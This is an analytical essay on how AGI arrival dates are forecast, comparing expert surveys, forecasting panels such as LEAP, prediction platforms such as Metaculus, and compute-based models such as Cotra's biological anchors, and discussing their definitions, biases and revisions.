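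The gap between HLMI and FAOL is four times as large. The two milestones are nearly the same by definition, yet their dates were 69 years apart in 2023 and more than 60 years apart in both earlier surveys. If taken literally, the dates would mean that machines will outperform people at every task, including AI research, for two generations before they can do every job. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers expected the world to have such machines and "effectively sit on that for several generations".

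The gap is already there in the raw answers, so averaging isn't the main cause. When given fixed probabilities, the median respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away and a 50% chance of FAOL 70 years away. AI Impacts chose at random who would see which question, so it did not ask different kinds of people about each.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. One is that only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. This can explain part of the gap but probably not most of it. In the average forecast, HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, while FAOL has only a 20% chance by 2051. For the assumption alone to account for this, respondents would have to see about a 60% chance that a disaster or a halt stops progress before mid-century.

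The other difference is what people had been thinking about just before they answered. Those who got the FAOL question had first predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and predicted a date for that too. They therefore reached the FAOL question with a hard-to-automate job in mind, perhaps priest or nursery teacher, and its date set a minimum for their answer. People who got the HLMI question had not been asked about specific jobs first. "Every task" is an abstract phrase, and it may make a machine-learning researcher think of the sort of task that appears in machine-learning papers. This seems the most plausible explanation, and AI Impacts could test it by asking about the same jobs before the HLMI question.

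Some respondents probably also ignored the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The instruction is easier to ignore when the question is about an occupation, which involves employers, licences and customers, than when it is about a task.

A further weakness of the published 50% date for FAOL is that it describes the view of rather few people. Adamczewski found that the probabilities people gave for 2080 and 2100 formed one cluster near zero and another near 100%. The answers for HLMI were widely spread but did not split in this way.

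Changing "tasks" to "occupations" in the question moves researchers' expected date for machines being able to do all human work by a lifetime, which would not happen if they had a settled expectation. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable, and this evidence gives that view some support. The surveys are fairly good evidence that expected dates moved earlier after 2022, because both waves used the same wording, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular year.

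Readers usually see only the earlier of the two dates, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported an HLMI or FAOL date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. This pattern tends to favor people who argue for short timelines, though writers may choose HLMI simply because it is easier to explain.

### The AAAI survey on scaling

Critics of short timelines often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The AAAI questioned 475 people, mostly academics, for a report on the future of AI research. According to the report, 76% of them thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

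The question concerns the route to AGI and doesn't mention a date, so people who doubt the route may still expect AGI early. For example, a respondent might give current approaches a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040 and think that, if they fail, there is a 40% chance that somebody finds a better approach that gets there by then. This person belongs to the 76%, yet gives AGI a 52% chance by 2040. Another respondent could be certain that scaling will produce AGI but expect it to take until 2080 because chips and power stations are slow to build.

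What counts as a current approach is also unclear. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, attributes recent progress to four things: training on more text, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), letting models work longer on each problem, and software that lets them act as agents. A respondent who took "scaling" to mean only the first could answer "very unlikely" and see progress from the other three as support for that answer, while one who counted all four as current approaches would have to treat the same progress as evidence for scaling.

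The AAAI result shows that most respondents thought something was missing, which is a reason for wide uncertainty. This view conflicts with forecasts that simply extend present trends to AGI, but not with every forecast of an early date.

### Who answers, and whether they can forecast

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that the many researchers who aren't very worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who took part.

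Grace replied to this kind of criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few quit because they disliked the subject. The 15% response rate is also not low for a survey of this type. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but its results suggest a rate of only about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

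Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as everyone else's. So the figure did not result from AI safety enthusiasts answering the survey in large numbers.

These replies mainly defended the survey's results on risk, and they are a weaker defence of its dates. A researcher who isn't worried about AI may still expect it soon, and one who thinks the whole subject seems like science fiction may not respond. The most useful check on the dates is who took part. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and they expected HLMI earlier. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years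 for those from North America. Correcting for the lower response rate among Asian-educated researchers would make the 2023 date slightly earlier.

Surveys of AI researchers would still be biased even if every researcher responded, because optimists are more likely to enter the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this among the limitations of surveys. This bias would make the dates too early by an unknown amount.

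AI researchers also have no special training in forecasting. Knowing how to build a model is different from knowing how fast a field will move over thirty years, which also depends on money, politics and chip factories. In *Does the AI survey paper say experts are biased in any direction?*, a critic of AI Impacts' survey work complained that the paper listed reasons to trust the experts' foresight but did not discuss whether they had any. Grace and colleagues are more careful in the later paper, writing that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and that nobody should take the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

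Grace points out in the AI Impacts FAQ that the answers are so scattered that most must be fairly inaccurate, although the combined forecast may still be good. She defends the surveys on the grounds that governments cannot avoid guessing. A decision to regulate AI or leave it alone already rests on some view of what is coming, and the guesses of several thousand informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a fair argument for running the surveys, but it does not show that 2047 is a more reliable date than 2060.

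Other projects have tried to get round the problem by choosing people differently or asking them more often. Dan Faggella's firm Emerj has polled researchers it selected itself, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month. Better general forecasting skills might not improve AI researchers' predictions, however. Todd compared predictions with AI progress over the eighteen months to October 2026 and found that the experts had done better than the superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups had expected slower progress, though eighteen months is a short test for forecasts that run to 2047 and beyond.

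## Panels of forecasters and prediction platforms

AI Impacts writes to thousands of researchers, most of whom never reply. A forecasting panel recruits a few hundred people and questions them repeatedly, so its organisers can see whether individuals have changed their minds. Panel questions usually define in detail what would count as a yes. Panellists also write down their reasons, and some have a forecasting record that others can check.

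In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) use the term "superforecasters" for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in any year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions that were resolved fairly soon, and nobody has a record on questions about 2060.

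Distant dates also make it hard to reward accuracy. An organiser can pay for a good forecast about next year, but a prize due in 2100 would do little to motivate forecasters now. Panels have instead tried rewarding people for persuasive arguments and asking them to predict what other people will think. Both methods affect how their AI dates should be interpreted.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Hadshar, the process had four stages, and forecasters worked partly in teams. The organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and written arguments that improved other people's predictions. Forecasters made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

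Two of the questions were about AI timelines. One asked how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm, by a given year, that AGI exists. The other asked when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying hard to identify it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

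| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Date of the four-skill system | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

Some of these numbers come from small groups. About 30 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, and only five of the experts specialised in AI.

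Superforecasters gave lower numbers than experts on most of the tournament's questions, and the gap was widest on AI. One team traced its disagreement to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Members with early dates cited the language models of the previous year or two, while the others cited some 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. Several teams also recorded the argument that scaling up existing methods would not be enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that came due by mid-2025.

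The reasons forecasters give in writing show that they borrow from one another. One team arguing for earlier dates cited the prediction website Metaculus, the AI Impacts survey and individual forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil, and suggested deferring to some of them. So when a survey, a panel and a website give similar dates, those dates may come from one estimate instead of several independent ones.

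Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 2.75%, and the median expert at 19%. So the superforecasters thought it quite likely that Bostrom would announce AGI this century, but very unlikely that the economy would grow that fast. Quoting their AGI dates as dates for human obsolescence would be a mistake, since machines that did all work better and more cheaply than people would probably make the economy grow much faster than it ever has.

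A follow-up survey over the next few months supports this. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or some comparably profound transformation, and the median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070. Interpolating linearly between superforecasters' tournament answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance of Bostrom's announcement by 2070. The difference in definition is the most likely reason for the gap, though the follow-up also surveyed more superforecasters and did not reward them for accuracy.

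Even good forecasters can disagree widely. Hadshar reports that in January 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. The group defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts. Three months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given Bostrom's announcement a 1% chance by the same year. ChatGPT's release in between can hardly explain a thirtyfold difference.

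### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and asks new questions every month. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at the leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation.

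For many quantities, panellists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates instead of one best guess. Murphy and colleagues could therefore separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people, and found that each accounted for about half of the total variation. For example, a quarter of the experts gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. AI agents solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Forecasts differed little by type of expert. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists, nor were people in industry noticeably more hopeful than academics.

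The panel made its AGI forecast between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It used the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition of AGI, which sets a 90th-percentile standard in every desk occupation and a limit on cost. A footnote in the institute's summary describes AGI less precisely, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That would be a higher standard of skill with no limit on cost. The detailed definition is the one to use. Its hardest requirement may be that it covers every desk occupation, because falling short in just one would delay the date.

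The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median year if they do. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' date for the four-skill system was 14 years later than the experts', so on this evidence superforecasters no longer predict later dates than experts.

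Because 2050 is a conditional date, the experts' overall chance of AGI by then is about 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability would have to be 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' conditional figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), which suggests that the overall chance reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058.

That date is approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. For example, three panellists might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 60% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 50%, 90% and 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 47.5%, 72% and 24%, so the median is 47.5%. Only the individual answers could show in which direction the real panel's figure is off.

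The dates are also for when panellists will agree that AGI has arrived, which could be before or after it does. Nobody is likely to test a machine against good professionals in every occupation, so panellists will have to use their judgement, and they might accept a system too early or years after it qualifies. The requirement that the system be commercially available could also delay the date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the wave of May and June, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A government that kept a capable enough system off the market would postpone AGI as LEAP defines it without slowing research.

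#### Whether the panel has changed its mind

LEAP has not yet published a second round of the AGI question, but it has repeated a question about AI's impact. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, panellists divided 100% among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

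In the later round, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The combined 35% for levels 9 and 10 is higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the panel's other answers. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from averages and the second from medians, but it suggests that some experts expect AI to matter as much as farming did even before it can match professionals at everything.

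A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both rounds. The experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The most common favourite among superforecasters rose from level 7 to level 8. These changes are modest, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The second round closed in May 2026, so it doesn't capture any reaction to events that summer and autumn.

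Panellists' shorter-range forecasts are more concrete. In the same wave, they forecast when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers an earlier wave, in which panellists forecast AI scores on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it shortly after the survey closed.

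Panellists' written reasons can change what a date means. In a wave published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat ForecastBench, a superforecaster benchmark, by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033. The institute's blog called the superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that, in the full report, many of those who predicted an early win thought it would mean little, because the benchmark uses a human baseline from 2024, leans towards data-heavy subjects such as weather and sport, and gives AI systems many attempts. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the reasons it quotes come from the panellists. AI beat the benchmark sooner than any of the three groups expected. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting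 Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, though their performance on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts, remains to be tested.

### The misreported 23%

One of LEAP's first questions described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. In the first release of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. Readers naturally took this as the experts' probability of something close to AGI by 2030.

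*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, points out that the survey asked panellists what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Their answers are therefore predicted vote shares, not the probability of each scenario. Someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may think that candidate is almost certain to win.

To adapt titotal's example, suppose a panellist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to say so. On average, she expects 35% of the panel to vote "rapid", which is her best answer under the institute's squared-error scoring rule. Under a rule based on absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, because the slower outcome is more likely. Both answers differ from the 23% she believes. If someone with the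 same view of the panel answered 23%, her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 5%.

Probably few panellists did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it. The answers are therefore a mix of probabilities and vote shares that nobody can separate.

The institute corrected the paper, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel's vote because the vote can be scored, even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that such a question gets useful information even from a stubborn panellist who would call progress rapid whatever happened. He also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings.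 titotal accepted much of this, but wanted the institute to also ask for people's own probabilities and to score people on separate questions about the panel. That seems right, because a single number combines a forecaster's doubts about AI with their doubts about the other panellists.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also complained that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. If the slowest scenario is already ambitious, panellists who expect less progress have no option that fits their view, and the list may make fast progress seem normal.

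The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of the problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, but the answers still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. In the May and June 2026 wave, the institute instead used the slow and rapid scenarios as assumptions. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

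### A pilot survey on runaway progress

In 2025 METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, worked with the institute on a smaller, more technical survey of eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked the participants whether automated AI research would make progress much faster. They measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

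Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, or three times the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

METR then asked how various test results would change these numbers. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5%. So the two groups had mostly disagreed about whether AI would soon be able to do such projects. Beating humans on an existing set of day-long research tasks would have changed their forecasts little, since many already expected it by 2027. The groups differed more over what would follow if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the expert forecasters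 thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took the acceleration to imply AGI and expected AGI to transform energy use, whereas superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder such changes. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had similarly expected AGI but not explosive growth.

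The pilot's eighteen participants were too few to represent any wider group, and only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. METR warned that some of the medians were fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The pilot is more useful for showing where participants disagreed than for its percentages.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time. It combines the forecasts into a community prediction, which gives a nearly continuous record of opinion since 2020. The drawback is that the participants are self-selected.

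Metaculus's two main AGI questions set quite different standards. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks about a single system that can explain how it works and pass a set of tests. These include doing the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the page, and exploring all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets a harder standard. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio as well as text, do well on programming problems and questions from many fields, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

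| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | question not yet open |
| 2022, early in the year | October 2042 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |

The early figures for weakly general AI come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the October 2022 figures from Hadshar. Most of the drop came before ChatGPT. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were already attributing the drop to models such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed that year had barely changed their dates. Metaculus forecasters either noticed the trend sooner or reacted more strongly to impressive demonstrations. The group was also changing, growing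 from about 20 forecasters on the weaker question at the start to 747 by the time of The Decoder's report.

The Metaculus medians for general AI and weakly general AI both moved later in 2025. In February the median for general AI was April 2030, and forecasters gave it a 25% chance of arriving before October 2026. By October 2025 the median had moved three years later. Some of that shift would have happened just because months passed without general AI, but a rough calculation suggests this explains at most half of it, so forecasters had probably become more doubtful too. The median for weakly general AI had stayed in 2026 from 2023 until February 2025, and moved later after that.

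A date quoted from one Metaculus question may not fit the platform's forecasts on related questions. At the end of October 2025, the median forecast for weakly general AI was October 2027, and the median forecast for the gap between that and the first superintelligence was about 33 months. Together they put superintelligence in July 2030, three years before the date for general AI. Medians don't strictly add, though, and only 332 people had answered the question about the gap, against some 1,800 for general AI. Superintelligence could also arrive before AI can build a model car, which the general AI question requires.

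Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Barnett's question onto a play-money prediction market, where people trade on the answer instead of posting a forecast. Its average answer is about 2036. The long tail of late dates pulls that average above the median, so it could reflect much the same view as the Metaculus forecast. Few people have traded on the question, and one determined trader could probably move the average.

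In late 2025, Metaculus's date for general AI was more than twenty years earlier than the late 2050s that LEAP's answers imply. Part of the gap must come from the definitions, because a system could pass Metaculus's four fixed tests long before it outperformed good professionals in every desk job, as LEAP requires. Metaculus's robot requirement should make its date later, since LEAP's definition includes no physical work. The rest of the gap probably comes from who answers. LEAP's organisers chose its experts for their standing in their fields, while people who forecast AGI on Metaculus chose the subject themselves, much like the people whose published predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected.

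## Dates worked out from computing power

Forecasters can also calculate a date instead of surveying people. They usually estimate how much computation human-level AI requires, project how much developers will be able to afford each year, and find the first year in which developers can afford enough. The main advantage over a survey is that the inputs are visible, so a critic who thinks one is wrong can change it and see how far the date moves.

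### Computers compared with brains

Hans Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did some of its work, such as detecting edges and movement. In a 1997 essay he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he arrived at about 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Ray Kurzweil made similar comparisons with several brain regions and in 2005 chose 10¹⁶ to be conservative. Both men then projected the falling price of computing forward to get their dates.

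Their estimates differ by a factor of 100. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it takes about 13 years to close that gap. Other estimates of the brain's computation lie much further apart, according to Muehlhauser, who in 2015 listed the dates that several versions of the method gave. One put the key year at around 2019 and another between 2042 and 2087. A third, which drew on a workshop about copying brains into software, estimated that AI would compete with a worker paid $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 or 2055, depending on the assumptions.

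Muehlhauser put very little weight on any of these dates, mainly because a fast enough computer still needs a program. He quoted a remark that people have probably had the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but still can't build tiny robots that find their own energy and make homes in the wild. The amount of hardware an ability needs also depends on the algorithm, since a better one can do the same job on a slower machine.

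### Cotra's biological anchors

By 2020 researchers had a partial answer to the problem of the missing program. Neural networks learn from examples, and they had kept getting better as they grew larger and had more data. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI. Moravec and Kurzweil had considered only what it would take to run one. Cotra warned that many of her inputs were still uncertain. Her target was transformative AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes as AI that causes a transition as impressive as the Industrial Revolution. Such an AI would probably have to be about as smart as people.

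Nobody knew how much training that would take. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be right. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she spread 90% of the weight across the anchors. The other 10% covered the possibility that all of them were much too low.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Weight |
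|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
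| Evolution | The computation of all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor implies | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors assume a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's size, its data and its performance, then give the number of training examples it needs. The last input is the horizon, which is how long the network has to act before it gets feedback. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one learning to run a company might wait months. For example, a network that does 10¹⁵ operations a second and needs 10¹³ examples would take 10²⁸ operations to train if each example lasted a second, and about 10³³ if each lasted a day.

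The lifetime anchor is the lowest. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for thirty years, or about a billion seconds, does 10²⁴ in total. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020. Training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁴, and it still didn't match people at everything, so Cotra was right to give this anchor little weight. The evolution anchor is the highest, and tiny worms called nematodes account for nearly all of it.

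To project what developers could afford, Cotra used effective compute:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly at first and then more slowly, up to a ceiling set by the size of the economy. She also assumed that computation per dollar would double about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. For each year, her model gave the probability that somebody could afford to train transformative AI. Building it could take longer, and she made no allowance for outside events that might halt research.

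### A crossing year in round numbers

Suppose that at the start of 2020 the largest training run used 10²⁴ operations, and that human-level AI would have taken 10³⁴ with the algorithms of the day. Effective compute then has to grow ten-billionfold. If each year spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.25 times as much computation as the year before, and algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.25 × 2 = 5 each year. It reaches the required level after log(10¹⁰) ÷ log(5) = 14.3 years, in 2034.

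If algorithms improve twice as fast, doubling in efficiency every six months, they become four times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, and the crossing comes in 2030.

Spending can't double forever, so the last column of this table holds it flat from 2030.

| Requirement | Yearly gain from algorithms | Crossing if spending keeps doubling | Crossing if spending stops growing in 2030 |
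|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁴ | 2 times | 2034 | 2037 |
| 10³⁴ | 4 times | 2030 | 2030 |
| 10³⁷ | 2 times | 2038 | 2045 |
| 10³⁷ | 4 times | 2033 | 2034 |

A thousandfold mistake about the computing power required moves the date by only three or four years while growth is fast, but by eight years if growth is slow and spending levels off. Errors in the growth rates therefore affect the date in two ways: they move it directly, and they change how far other errors move it.

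### The 2050 median and its revisions

In 2020 Cotra put the median for transformative AI at about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. Her exact numbers matter less if the question is only whether there will be enough computation this century. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy pointed out on his blog, Cold Takes, that the world would probably go from having too little computation to run a brain-sized model to having more than enough, even by quite conservative estimates.

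Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in August 2022, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The most important change was her target, which had been an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, since the resulting AI could speed up everything else. A narrower job should need a smaller network and shorter horizons. She also found that her starting figure for computation per dollar was nearly ten times too low. In the example above, where effective compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold error shifts the date by only about a year and a half.

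She has since moved further. In a later exchange she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone than transformative AI. In her 2020 model, the chances were roughly 5% by 2028 and 10% by 2032. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform top human experts within the year. By March she said her January forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

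### Algorithmic progress as the main error

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in early 2026. He used John Crox's comparison of Cotra's and Tom Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Davidson had extended Cotra's model in 2023 to let AI speed up its own development, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson had both expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. The ten-billionfold gap in the example would take 18 years to close at the expected rate and less than ten at the actual rate.

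Alexander found that Cotra's biggest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, though she didn't account for developers training their models for longer. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall.

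Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image-recognition programs. They found that a 2019 program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a 2012 program, to do equally well, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra then lowered this figure, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Even the original 1.7 was far below the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI measured. According to Alexander, later research showed that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with a task's difficulty, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

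When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030 as the date for AGI. Alexander thinks this supports the model's structure, since with one or two inputs corrected it would have produced a remarkably good forecast in 2020. His verdict is premature because AGI has not arrived. So far, the 2030 date only agrees with current opinion, which rests partly on extrapolations like this one.

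A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed a respectable answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other input if her figure for algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander replied that she had little freedom with that figure, because there was almost no research to draw on. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision contained about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, so in 2020 she could have reached an earlier date in several ways. Outsiders cannot tell whether social pressure shaped her estimate, but the commenter's reply shows how much room for judgement the model leaves.

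### Whether the brain is the right reference

The best-known attack on the report came in 2021 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades. *Bio Anchors*, an archived post by Alexander, sets out his case. Yudkowsky thought forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors at all. Evolution and engineers use different materials and methods, so the computation a brain uses may reveal little about what a machine needs, much as a bird's diet reveals little about how much fuel an airliner burns. He also expected progress to come from new paradigms that make AI much easier to build, which a steady rate of algorithmic improvement can't represent. He therefore thought Cotra's date was too late, because if existing methods weren't going to work until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

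Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that they hardly affected the result. The high and low ones roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the dates. This defence works against people who mocked the nematodes but not against Yudkowsky, because if the brain is the wrong reference, the middle anchor is as unfounded as the extreme ones. A better defence is that the date depends on the logarithm of the computing requirement, so an anchor can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still give a date within a few years of the right one.

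Alexander sees only one break in the trend since 2020. In 2024 developers began to let models work for longer on each problem, and the length of task the models could complete started to grow faster. He considers this too small to be the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind. It is still awkward for Cotra's method, because the gain came from computation that models use while answering, which her estimates of training costs left out.

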